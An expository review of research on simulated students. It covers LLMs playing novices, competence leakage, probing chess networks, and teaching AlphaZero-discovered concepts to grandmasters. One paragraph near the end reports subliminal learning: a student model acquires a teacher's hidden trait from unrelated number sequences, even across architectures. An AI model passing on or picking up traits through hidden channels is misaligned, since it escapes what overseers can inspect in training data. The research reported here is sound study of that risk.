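Two questions can be equally hard but differ greatly in discrimination. Suppose both have a difficulty of 0, but the discrimination, a, is 0.5 for the first and 2 for the second. Students with abilities of −1 and 1 answer the first question correctly 38 and 62 percent of the time, and the second 12 and 88 percent of the time.

Measuring learning requires steep questions, where the chance of success rises sharply with ability. If a lesson raises a student's ability from −0.5 to 0.5, that chance rises by 12 percentage points on the flatter question and by 46 on the steeper one. A test made of flat questions could miss the effect of a good lesson unless very many people took the test.

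Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, tested whether untrained models can predict a question's discrimination, measured as the correlation between answering it correctly and the total test score. They had 42 models estimate this value for 793 Cambridge reading questions under four prompts, one neutral and three describing a weak, average or strong test-taker. Among questions for learners at the same level of English, the median rank correlation between the estimates and the real values was 0.012, which is practically no relationship. The best of the 168 combinations of model and prompt reached 0.17.

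The researchers then had the models answer the questions and treated the 168 combinations of model and prompt as students. For each question, they measured whether the combinations that got it right also did better on the rest. This raised the correlation to 0.23. When they used only the four prompts of a single model, the average correlation was −0.006, so the information came from differences between models. Only 8 of the 42 models scored in the right order when prompted to answer as weak, average and strong test-takers, and the average gap between weak and strong was about half a percentage point.

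A correlation of 0.23 can still help an editor who has time to review a fifth of the questions. Reviewing the fifth with the lowest estimates would catch 41 percent of the questions that discriminate poorly, about twice as many as reviewing a random fifth. Ormerod's correlation of 0.45 suggests that training on real answers helps considerably, though that figure comes from different questions and a single school grade.

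### What a difficulty ranking leaves out

A good ranking lets a teacher order exercises from easy to hard and a publisher decide which new questions to try on people first. Neither needs exact pass rates, which a ranking doesn't supply. In the fractions study, Mistral Small 3.2 with randomly assigned profiles ranked the problems fairly well (0.74) but overestimated their difficulty by 2.8 units on average, enough to turn a 50 percent chance of success into 6 percent. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) used 489 questions from the same national assessment to place 11 models on the ability scale of real students. No combination of model and prompt matched the average student across subjects and grades.

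A ranking also doesn't show what mistakes students make, which a teacher would need to know. In the classroom simulation, the most popular wrong answer among simulated students was also the most popular among real ones for 31 to 47 percent of the questions, depending on the model. For a question with four options, picking one of the three wrong answers at random would match about a third of the time.

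As with generated game levels, a question's difficulty does not show whether people can learn to answer it. Suppose English-speaking adults who know no Hungarian answer two questions. In the first, they have ten seconds to find the remainder of 52,714 divided by 9 without paper. In the second, they choose the correct summary of a Hungarian paragraph from five options. If 20 percent answer each question correctly and the average ability is 0, both questions have a difficulty of about 1.4.

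Suppose about 20 percent of students can find the remainder when 52,714 is divided by 9, and about 20 percent can answer a question about a paragraph in Hungarian. A perfect difficulty estimate would give both questions the same score. A teacher can explain in five minutes that adding up the digits, and repeating until one digit is left, gives the remainder: 5 + 2 + 7 + 1 + 4 is 19, 1 + 9 is 10, and 1 + 0 is 1. (A final 9 means that the remainder is 0.) Afterward, perhaps 80 percent would succeed with a new number, while five minutes of Hungarian would leave the score on a new paragraph at about 20 percent. If a control group did not improve, the learning gains would be 60 points for the remainder question and zero for the Hungarian one.

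A researcher could add the five-minute lesson to the prompt and retest the simulated class. But as with the language models in the tutoring software, a higher score might come from what the model already knew rather than from the lesson.

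## Whether a model playing a novice lacks knowledge or fails to use it

A language model told to act as a weak student may answer wrongly because it can't solve the problem, or because it isn't using a method that would solve it. The two cases look alike until someone tries to teach the model. A student who has never understood borrowing in subtraction needs an explanation of it, but a model that can already borrow may switch to the right answer after any hint. A researcher who scores the hint by that improvement will rate it far too highly.

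### Hints that work whatever they contain

Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, measured how much the content of a hint matters. They gave seven language models a problem and a student's wrong answer, told them to play that student, and then sent feedback. Targeted feedback addressed the misconception behind the answer. Misaligned feedback addressed a different misconception from the same area of mathematics, and generic feedback only said that the answer was wrong. Their selective flip score is

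SFS = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

where each F is the share of cases in which the model changed to the correct answer after targeted, misaligned or generic feedback. The table shows three of the models on arithmetic problems.

| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | SFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |

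The score is a rough measure of learning gain. Every simulated student starts with a wrong answer, and the two less useful kinds of feedback serve as the control, although the test repeats the same problem instead of using a new one. Targeted hints seem to teach nine in ten of the students played by the 70B model, but the figure falls to about one in ten after accounting for the control. Hidden knowledge can therefore make every lesson look good when there is no control group, and make good and bad lessons look alike when there is one, because the model solves the problem without them.

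Do and colleagues did not tell the models which misconception caused the wrong answer, so the models had to guess it. They also did not give the same feedback to real students. Some students would also find their mistake when told the answer was wrong, but it is hard to believe that 92 percent would.

### What Maia-2 represents at a low rating

The chess model Maia-2 can play as a beginner or an expert, depending on the rating it is given. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues examined what changes inside the network when only the rating changes. They selected 1,147,280 Lichess positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating setting, giving up more than 10 percentage points of winning chances. In each position, its predicted move switches to the best move at some higher setting and stays the same at all settings above that.

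The low settings might represent less of what matters in a position, or they might represent the same things and use them differently. To find out, the researchers used probes. After each of its two attention blocks, Maia-2 represents a position as 1,024 numbers. A probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to answer one yes or no question, such as whether the piece on e4 has more attackers than defenders. The researchers fit the weights on some positions with known answers and test the probe on others. If the probe does well, the answer can be recovered from the network's internal numbers with a simple weighted sum.

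The probes covered 172 concepts that a program can determine from the current board, including threats on each square, forks and pins. Half of the positions contained the concept being tested, so guessing would score 50 percent. The probes averaged about 96 percent accuracy, and accuracy for a given concept typically varied by about half a percentage point across the 11 rating settings. Probes fitted at the highest setting were right 93 percent of the time when tested at the lowest.

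Some of this stability may come from the network's design. The first layers process the board before the rating has any influence, so what they compute could persist at every rating setting. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information when it picks a move.

The researchers therefore tried to get better moves from the low settings. For each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions, they retrained a copy of the output layer, which turns the 1,024 numbers into a score for each move. They kept the rest of the network fixed, so the new layer could only reweight what the low setting had already computed. In a separate experiment, they left the output layer unchanged and amplified internal features associated with the concept, using randomly chosen features as a control. The table shows how often each version picked the best move.

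| Rating setting | Original | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Retraining nearly closed the gap between the weak and strong settings. The new layers could have learned corrections specific to the weak settings, so the researchers also trained some layers on the highest setting alone. Those layers still reached 80.0 percent in the lowest band. The information needed for the better move is therefore present when Maia-2 plays as a beginner.

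However, each new layer works only for its own concept. On positions that depended on other concepts, it did worse than the original layer in every band except the lowest. A layer trained only on positions where a threatened piece needs help can learn to help it every time, but a player has to notice which of many features matters. The experiment did not turn the beginner setting into a strong general player. It also covered only concepts visible on the current board, and weak players may differ from strong ones mainly in planning several moves ahead.

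### Beginners who know and beginners who don't

Jiao and colleagues didn't test human players, who can also fail to use what they know. A beginner may point out an attacked knight when asked but still leave it there in a three-minute game. Maia-2 at a low setting may resemble that player, who might only need a reminder to check for threats. Another beginner may not know what a pin is and need an explanation. If both play the same bad move, they look the same in the game records that Maia-2 learned from. Researchers could show players rated 1100 the same positions without a clock, ask them about the threats and pins, and compare their answers with the moves they choose in games.

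This distinction matters if we train a network like Maia-2 on a lesson and measure how much its beginner setting improves, because the network may only have to start using information that a person would first have to acquire.

### Why a prompt cannot make a model forget

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues argue in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* that language models face the same difficulty, which they call the competence paradox. Their argument has four premises:

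1. A simulated student is valid only if its behavior follows from what the student knows at that moment, including the gaps and misconceptions that cause errors.
2. Developers train language models to be broadly capable, to correct themselves and to be helpful.
3. A prompt cannot remove a method that a model has learned, so expert knowledge goes on shaping its answers when it plays a novice.
4. Its mistakes therefore tend to be superficial changes to an expert solution, without a stable misconception behind them.

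They conclude that novice-like answers don't show that a simulation reflects a student's knowledge. The designer has to state what the student can access and then enforce that limit.

The Maia-2 results support the third premise, at least for a chess network, since changing the rating left the measured knowledge in place. The fourth premise follows less securely from the third, because Maia-2 keeps its knowledge and still predicts weak players' moves, including their mistakes, better than a weakened engine does. A model can therefore retain knowledge and still imitate well what a person does now, but the retained knowledge is a bigger problem when the simulated person has to learn something.

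Yuan and colleagues propose that every simulated student should come with a label from E0 to E4. The examples in the table are simplified.

| Level | What the designer specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Nothing beyond a role | "Act like a weak student" |
| E1 | A fixed list of what the student knows and doesn't know | A student who cannot borrow, whatever happens in the lesson |
| E2 | A state that changes according to a stated rule | A mastery score that rises after each correct answer |
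| E3 | Misconceptions that cause the errors | A student who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger |
| E4 | States and changes fitted to real learners' records | A learning rate estimated from students' answers and checked on later ones |

Of the five existing systems classified, two are at E1, one is at E2, two are at E3 and none are at E4. A system is supposed to meet the requirements of all the levels below its own, but a student with a permanent misconception fits the description of E3 without having the rule for change that E2 requires.

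For scoring lessons, the rule for how the simulated learner changes matters most. In systems labelled below E4, that rule may be the designer's guess, and then the predicted learning gain depends on that guess. Yuan and colleagues warn of a "pedagogical placebo", a simulated student who masters a difficult concept right after a simple hint and so teaches the teacher bad habits. They did not test whether systems with a higher label avoid this problem.

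### Simulated pupils who know too much

Competence leakage occurs when a simulated novice shows knowledge or reasoning that the novice is supposed to lack. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) looked for it in 3,339 utterances by simulated elementary school pupils, drawn from 130 conversations with teachers. GPT-4o or GPT-5.3 played each pupil, using a detailed profile of what that pupil knew.

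One pupil, Raphael, is meant to always subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so for him 325 − 74 is 351. When a teacher asked how many apples would remain if someone took 30 from 325, the simulated Raphael correctly answered 295, not the 315 his method gives. In another exchange he explained exactly what was wrong with the method he was supposed to believe in.

Human reviewers marked 488 violations of the profiles. Knowledge or methods beyond the profile accounted for 67 percent of them in the subtraction task, 55 percent in a science task and 37 percent in an addition task. In another 8 to 12 percent, the simulated pupil recognized a misconception or learned something against instructions. The researchers chose only conversations with at least one violation, so the counts don't show how common leakage is. The profiles also forbid some plausible behavior. If a teacher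 explains borrowing, Raphael has to return to his old method on the next problem, whereas a real pupil might learn.

The researchers then replayed situations that had caused leakage. In the subtraction task, GPT-5.3 violated the profile 62 percent of the time when it received only the teacher's last question, and 70 to 90 percent of the time when the earlier conversation was included or regenerated. A test of isolated questions would therefore miss much of the problem. More capable models generally leaked less, though the comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-5.3 because it had already failed in these situations. Giving GPT-5.5 more time to reason did not reduce leakage, and slightly increased it in conversations.

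Leakage can also show in a simulated student's reasoning. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, used 630 remarks that ten students made while talking through chemistry problems. GPT-4.1 was given what a student had just said and prompted to continue as a novice. After the remark "Two atoms", it wrote a step-by-step solution to the whole problem. Its continuations were longer than the students' and stuck much more closely to what came before, and giving it more information about the problem made this worse.

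GPT-4.1 also overestimated the students. They got about 36 percent of the steps right, but its average estimate of their chances was 69 percent, or 83 percent when it was given more information. Its estimates hardly distinguished the steps students got right from those they got wrong (AUC 0.53 to 0.57). The prompts didn't describe how novices think, so these results reflect the model's default behavior and don't show how much better instructions could help.

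Borchers and colleagues point out that people have limited working memory, which makes them pause, lose their train of thought and leave sentences unfinished. A language model does not have this limit in the same form. It may follow all ten dependent steps of an explanation when a student would get lost at the fourth, even if the material is new to both.

### Making a model repeat its mistakes

Novice programmers often run into the same error repeatedly. Wang, Cohn and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this in *BEAGLE* with a language model that writes Python programs for physics problems. BEAGLE uses Bayesian knowledge tracing to determine which concepts the simulated student has mastered, and it blocks some concepts completely. A separate component, fitted to records of real students, controls when the simulated student plans, writes code or looks for errors. BEAGLE also hides error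 messages while the simulated student is working impulsively.

The language model first writes a plan, which may be flawed. A second prompt then has it turn the plan into code without letting it improve the plan. The table shows how often a type of error recurred later in the same attempt.

| Simulated student | Repeated errors |
|---|---|
| Plain language model | 7.8% |
| BEAGLE with planning and coding merged | 65.3% |
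| BEAGLE | 86.2% |
| BEAGLE without knowledge tracing | 90.2% |
| SimStudent | 92.0% |

Separating planning from coding makes a large difference, presumably because a model that does both silently corrects mistakes in the plan. Removing knowledge tracing did not make the simulated student repeat errors less often, so repeated errors are poor evidence that it lacks knowledge. SimStudent's high rate of repeated errors comes from rigid rules that mechanically reproduce the same error.

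Wang and colleagues consider 86.2 percent realistic because it falls between the rates for the plain model and SimStudent, but both are programs, so the comparison doesn't show what rate is realistic for people. The plain model also had few chances to repeat anything because it finished in about six steps, while BEAGLE took about 29. In a separate test, 71 people tried to tell BEAGLE's work from real students' work and were right 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance. This is good evidence that BEAGLE's work looks realistic, but a model can produce realistic work without lacking any knowledge.

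One example shows how much knowledge remains. With Python's mathematics library blocked, the simulated student wrote its own sine function that divided the angle in degrees by 90. The result is correct at 0 and 90 degrees but wrong in between (0.33 instead of 0.5 at 30 degrees). A student who knows trigonometry but not the library might do this, but not someone who has never heard of a sine.

### Stating what the student knows

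In *HACHIMI-II*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Yuan and colleagues' remedy in which the prompt limits the student's knowledge, reasoning and confidence. They compared it with other methods on the science section of Brazil's national secondary school exam, using one large language model throughout. The table divides 7,200 real students into thirds by their share of correct answers.

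| | Weakest third | Middle third | Strongest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real students | 22% | 39% | 61% |
| Plain role-play | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Role-play with stated limits | 81% | 82% | 83% |
| Role-play with the student's history | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| HACHIMI-II | 15% | 39% | 68% |

Stating general limits across a whole science exam made almost no difference. Listing missing skills helped one strong model much more in Zhou and colleagues' fractions study, perhaps because a particular missing step is easier to act on than general limits.

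Instead of playing the student, HACHIMI-II describes the student in the third person, predicts whether and where the student will go wrong on the next question, and then writes an answer containing any error it predicted. One question asks for the average speed of someone who walks 300 meters at 10 meters per minute and returns at 15. The correct answer is 12, but HACHIMI-II predicted that a certain third-grader would average the two speeds and answer 12.5. The child did get the question wrong, while all three role-playing methods answered 12. On the Brazilian exam, real students had an average accuracy of 39 percent. HACHIMI-II averaged 38 percent with the prediction step and 80 percent without it.

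The comparison leaves out knowledge tracing models, which might match overall accuracy just as well. But HACHIMI-II also reproduces specific errors. In one set of tutoring conversations, it reproduced 31.5 percent of real errors with the same type, step and cause, compared with 17.2 percent for the best role-playing method.

The system needs its expert knowledge to do this, since it must know the correct method to predict where a child will depart from it. This makes it a promising model of what a student does now, but the researchers did not test what it predicts after a lesson. They predicted each turn in the tutoring conversations from the real student's earlier turns, which already reflected any learning up to that point.

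### Training in errors and training out knowledge

Training can change a model more deeply than prompting can. Real students' answers, which SMART used, are the obvious training data, but school records usually contain only final answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* that final answers alone were not enough to teach a model a misconception, however many they used. They used generated algebra solutions, which let them compare training with and without the intermediate steps.

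With the steps included, models learned a single misconception but also applied it to problems where it didn't belong. Mixing in as few as 25 percent correct examples fixed this. Other models learned ten misconceptions at once and could still solve the problems correctly when asked. A model can therefore learn to make convincing errors without losing the right method, and a simulated student built this way may recover too easily after a hint.

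Do and colleagues trained models to respond to the right hint and ignore the others, which raised the selective flip score by up to 0.56. Another language model generated the training examples, following instructions to behave as the researchers thought a student should. To learn how real students respond, a model would need records of what they did after different hints. *StudentSim* (2026) describes trained simulators but leaves comparing them with real students to controlled studies.

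Removing the knowledge would be a more direct remedy. Song, Guo and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, tried this on a 7-billion-parameter model using multiple-choice questions about Python. They trained the model toward plausible wrong answers on chosen topics, and its accuracy fell from about 85 percent to below 50 percent at the stronger settings. Another language model then coached the weakened one, and further training on the coach's explanations restored some of the lost accuracy.

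The weakened model may have learned to avoid the right answers while keeping the knowledge behind them, even though it appears to learn from a teacher as a novice would. Song and colleagues measured its answers and explanations, which cannot show whether it kept that knowledge. Probes like those used on Maia-2 could help, and so could comparing it with a model that had never trained on the topic. If the weakened model learned much faster, it would probably be recovering old knowledge. The researchers also had no human learners to compare it with, and they left a comparison with prompting to future work.

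### Starting from a weaker model

A smaller model is not necessarily a better novice, since being worse at a subject is different from having a student's particular gaps. Some smaller models did predict the difficulty of school mathematics questions better than larger ones. But the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, although it corrected itself less often than the 70-billion one, was no better at distinguishing useful hints from useless ones. WizardLM-2, with 7 billion parameters, overestimated the chemistry students even more than GPT-4.1 did. In the conversations with simulated pupils, the less capable models generally leaked more, perhaps because following a detailed profile is difficult.

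SimStudent avoids the problem by starting without the skill, but it needs hand-built preparation for each subject. Using a strategy that a chess engine has only just discovered partly avoids the problem for a language model, because the strategy can't have been in its training data. Leakage would still affect the background knowledge that a lesson relies on. For example, the model might be able to use an explanation that mentions open files and weak squares, while a beginner might not know those terms.

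## Testing machine-discovered strategies on a student agent

A student agent is an AI system that researchers train on an artifact to test whether the artifact can be taught. A language model playing a novice may already know what a lesson is meant to teach. Schut and colleagues reduced this problem by using a version of AlphaZero saved earlier in its training, which could play chess but did not yet choose the moves they wanted to teach.

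### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero's neural network gives every legal move a probability and estimates how good the position is. A tree search uses these outputs to explore continuations and choose a line of play. Each layer of the network turns the position into a list of numbers, 16,384 of them at layer 19. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a vector v, with one weight for each of these numbers. The weighted sum gives the amount of the concept in a position, as with the probes used on Maia-2.

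Nobody labels the concepts beforehand. The researchers take a line that the search chose and a line that it rejected, and assume that the chosen line contains more of some concept at every step. With z⁺ₜ for the network's numbers after t moves of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ for those of the rejected line, they look for

the v with the smallest Σ|vᵢ| such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

Keeping the sum of the weights small pushes most of them to zero, so the vector is sparse. A vector of zeros meets every condition as stated, so a working program has to require a minimum gap between the chosen and rejected lines. Suppose a layer has only three numbers. After two moves they are 5, 2, 1 in the chosen line and 2, 2, 3 in the rejected one, and after four moves they are 4, 3, 1 and 1, 3, 1. The first number is higher by 3 in the chosen line both times, so a single weight on that number is enough.

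Many vectors fit the real lines, so the researchers narrow the choice by adding rejected lines that branch off at later moves. For plans that prevent something, they reverse the inequality. They start with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, prefer different moves, because they want concepts that AlphaZero learned late.

To find examples of a concept, the researchers run the search on other positions and keep those where the chosen line scores higher on v than a rejected line at every step. Each position they keep becomes a puzzle, together with AlphaZero's continuation. They also need filters, because some vectors fit only the position they came from and others represent ideas that people already know.

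### Teaching an earlier AlphaZero

For each concept, the researchers choose the latest saved version of AlphaZero whose top move matches the teacher's in fewer than 20 percent of the concept's positions. They divide the positions at random into a training set and a test set, then train this student to match the teacher's move probabilities on the training set. The loss for one position is

KL = Σ P_teacher(m) × ln[P_teacher(m) / P_student(m)], summed over the legal moves m.

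If the teacher assigns two moves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the student assigns them 0.2 and 0.8, the loss is 0.83. When the student's probabilities change to 0.6 and 0.4, the loss falls to 0.09 and the two agree on the best move. The student's score is the share of test positions where they agree on the best move.

Students that trained on positions chosen for a concept learned it faster than a control student that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After fifty passes through a small set of examples, they matched a level that AlphaZero had reached after between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play.

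Students trained on the concept's positions also improved more than the control on random positions, so their gain may not come only from learning the concept. Those positions may be better training material in general, perhaps because they are harder. Training a control student on examples of a different concept would show how much of the gain comes from the concept itself.

This step removed 97.6 percent of the concepts. Schut and colleagues report that figure together with the 20 percent rule for choosing a student. Some concepts may therefore have been removed because every saved version already did too well on them to qualify as the student, even though they could be learned.

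The novelty filter then reconstructs each remaining vector twice, once from the main directions in AlphaZero's games and once from those in human games. A concept passes if AlphaZero's directions give the smaller error no matter how many directions the researchers use. This removed a further 27.1 percent, leaving 17 or 18 of the original thousand. The comparison covers only what people play, so it may leave out ideas they know but rarely get to use.

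### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each grandmaster received a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In phase 1, they solved the puzzles unaided. In phase 2, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. In phase 3, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

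| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Reported gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 |

The players gained five, three, two and one puzzles. Together they went from 13 of 52 (25 percent) to 24 of 51 (47 percent). The fourth player's counts actually give a gain of 9 percentage points; seven out of 16 would give 6.

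For example, in one puzzle the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreats to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the advanced pawn leaves Black's king weaker, so White can later sacrifice the queen and stand better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved. On this concept, one grandmaster went from solving none of the four puzzles to solving two.

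Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because a total gain of 11 puzzles spread over eight rises and two falls implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is then less than three standard errors above zero, which is still decent evidence that the players did better in phase 3. The evidence for any single player is weak. If the first grandmaster's five correct answers had been spread at random among the 24 puzzles, all five would have landed in phase 3 about one time in 50, and a gain of one puzzle is almost no evidence of improvement.

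The bigger weakness is that the grandmaster test had no control group, whereas the student agent was compared with one trained on random positions. The grandmaster test therefore measures only the first half of the learning gain formula, the change after exposure. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have learned to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general. After watching AlphaZero reject a dozen natural moves, a player may well distrust the next one. The researchers think that players at this level are less susceptible to such priming because they routinely search for hidden ideas, and they call the study a proof of concept.

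The same world champions could have served as their own controls if each had taken both tests on six concepts and studied only three of them, chosen at random. Any general improvement would then also have shown up on the three they didn't study.

### Does the student's success predict a person's?

The filter assumes that a person can probably learn what an earlier version of AlphaZero can learn. In their 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues warn that teaching an AI agent may be inherently different from teaching people. The student has the same architecture as the teacher and went through the same training up to the point where the researchers saved it. It may already compute most of what the concept requires and need only a few examples to learn the rest, whereas a person would have to learn all of it. If so, a concept that passes the filter may still be one that people can't learn.

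*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes an extreme example of how much a shared origin can matter. Cloud and colleagues found that a student language model can pick up a teacher's trait, such as a love of owls, from unrelated data such as number sequences, if both started from the same base model. No person could learn the trait from those numbers. One explanation for why the model can is that training on any of the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights closer to the teacher.

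Hidden transfer might also affect a student with a different origin. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports it between language models that shared neither starting weights nor architecture. In the chess study, the random positions used as a control also came from AlphaZero, so they should cancel much of any hidden transfer. They cannot cancel a student's advantage specific to the concept, such as a half-formed feature that no human player has.

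People can also learn a strategy that the student fails to learn. A person can read a sentence of explanation, ask a question or recall a similar game, while the student only adjusts its weights to match move probabilities. If AlphaZero picked up a strategy very early, there might be no suitable student to test it on, even though people could have overlooked it for centuries.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from AlphaZero's network, although it never trained on a human game. A student that represents king safety and material has at least some of the concepts a grandmaster would use. But the resemblance to human knowledge can fade in deeper layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found that the early layers of another network of grandmaster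 strength encoded human concepts with up to 85 percent accuracy, and deeper layers with 50 to 65 percent. Schut and colleagues searched layers 19 and 23, near the end of AlphaZero's network, because at those layers AlphaZero's games seemed to contain the most that human games lack.

*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) compared how well 30 university students and OpenAI's o3 model played chess puzzles when given the same descriptions of how to solve them. Some descriptions came from a chess book, and o3 wrote the others using an engine's analysis. The scores are average winning chances at the end of the puzzle, where perfect play gives 0.722. In the harder test, the researchers tried three opponent replies at each turn and continued with the one the player handled worst.

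| | o3 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Best reply only: no description | 0.480 | 0.452 |
| Best reply only: book | 0.646 | 0.573 |
| Best reply only: written by o3 | 0.722 | 0.604 |
| Three replies: no description | 0.387 | 0.437 |
| Three replies: book | 0.588 | 0.531 |
| Three replies: written by o3 | 0.619 | 0.513 |

The model and the people agreed on which descriptions were better in the easier test but disagreed in the harder one. That disagreement could be chance, because the gap in people's scores was only 0.018, while their scores varied by about 0.125. Both kinds of description helped both the model and the people, which suggests that a model can tell useful material from useless material more reliably than it can rank two useful descriptions. The players could see the descriptions as they played, so the experiment measured how well they could follow advice, not what they retained.

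### Why an unreliable filter can still help

Someone with a thousand concepts and four grandmasters does not need a perfect filter. The filter only has to raise the share of learnable concepts among those that reach people. By Bayes's rule,

share learnable after filtering / share learnable before = P(pass | people can learn it) / P(pass).

Suppose people could learn 50 of the thousand concepts, and the student passes ten of these along with 14 of the other 950. The filter discards 40 learnable concepts but raises the learnable share from 5 to 42 percent. If passing had nothing to do with human learning, about one of the 24 concepts that passed would be learnable, as in a random draw.

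Testing vectors on a student should improve somewhat on a random draw. If a vector fits one position by coincidence, its examples share no common idea, so neither a network nor a grandmaster can learn anything from them that applies to new positions. Removing such vectors helps even if the student is otherwise unlike people.

Researchers can check for this without a student. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) had language models explain an engine's preference with short programs that return yes or no for a position, such as "Black has a pawn on d6". A program should return yes after the engine's move and no after a weaker one. They scored each program on 24 new positions, including eight reached by playing the good line's early moves and then losing the advantage. The pawn is still on d6 in such a position, so that program wrongly returns yes and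 scores poorly.

Fifteen titled players compared pairs of explanations and preferred the higher-scoring one in 60.8 percent of 232 choices, with a 95 percent interval from 49.8 to 71.5. When Press and Golubev counted only the questions on which the players were unanimous, the figure was 77.5 percent. The players did not have to learn from the explanations, so an idea that holds in new positions may still be too hard for anyone to use in a game.

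Brinkmann and colleagues followed a machine's strategy as it spread through groups of people. They consider testing whether one AI system can teach a concept to another a promising way to choose concepts for people to learn, but they base this on recent work in chess, so their view adds no independent evidence.

### Teaching people the rejected concepts

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts that had passed the student test. The researchers didn't teach them any concepts that had failed, so the improvement rate for those is unknown. If it is also about 60 percent, selecting concepts with the student was no better than choosing them at random.

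The deciding experiment would teach people both concepts that passed the student test and concepts that failed it. Researchers would apply the same novelty filter to each group and match the groups on how many puzzles people solve beforehand. Every player would study some concepts from each group without knowing which was which, then solve new puzzles. The student test works to the extent that people improve more on the concepts that passed it. The researchers should also separate failed concepts that a student tried to learn from those that never had a suitable student, since only the former test the central assumption.

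This would take more than four people. In the grandmaster test, gains varied from concept to concept with a standard deviation of at least 1.1 puzzles. Researchers would need about 80 results for each kind of concept to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a puzzle. At three or four concepts per person, that is roughly 45 players. There are too few world champions for this, but there are plenty of international masters. However, Schut and colleagues suspect that only experts at the frontier can acquire such concepts, and that other players may need to be taught differently. Longer tests would reduce the number of players needed but take more of each player's time.

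### Searching for strategies that people can afford to use

AlphaZero's search puts no price on human effort, so Schut and colleagues had to look for teachable strategies afterward. The alternative is to include the price in the search. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) defines the resource-rationality of a strategy as the benefit of using it minus its cost. For a strategy h, with a cost λ for each mental step, this is

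RR(h) = E[reward from the final decision] − λ × E[number of steps].

*Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (Callaway, Jain and colleagues, 2022) made the steps visible with a game in which a spider crosses a web in three moves. Each location hides a gain or a loss, with equal probability, and the player can pay $1 to reveal one before setting off. The amounts are $2 or $4 on the first move, $4 or $8 on the second, and $24 or $48 on the third.

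Suppose a player has to choose between two paths and can reveal one location. If it contains a gain, the player takes that path. Otherwise, the player takes the other path, which is worth zero on average. Revealing a first location is worth (2 + 4)/4, or $1.50, on average, and revealing a last one is worth (24 + 48)/4, or $18. After the $1 fee, these values fall to $0.50 and $17. If the fee were $2, revealing a first location would cost more than it is worth.

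For the full game, a computer calculated the value of every possible inspection in every state of knowledge. The best strategy is to inspect the final destinations first and, after finding a 48, go straight there without inspecting the route. A tutor taught players this strategy. After each click, it made them wait in proportion to how bad their choice was and highlighted what they should have inspected. One control group received feedback only on its moves, and another received none.

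The table shows scores on later problems without feedback. A score of 0 represents a random path, and 100 represents the best strategy the researchers could compute or approximate. Each row is a separate experiment with about 50 to 240 people per group.

| Test | Tutor | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same game | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Five-step game, same day | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
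| Five-step game, a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Game with equal stakes at every step | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| Planning a cheap road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

This is much stronger evidence of learning than the grandmaster test. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, the controls practiced just as much, and the benefit lasted at least a day. The benefit was smaller on the road trip, where the tutor's lead over feedback on moves could be due to chance. In another experiment, people kept using the strategy in a setting where it had no particular advantage, so they had learned the strategy better than they had learned when to use it.

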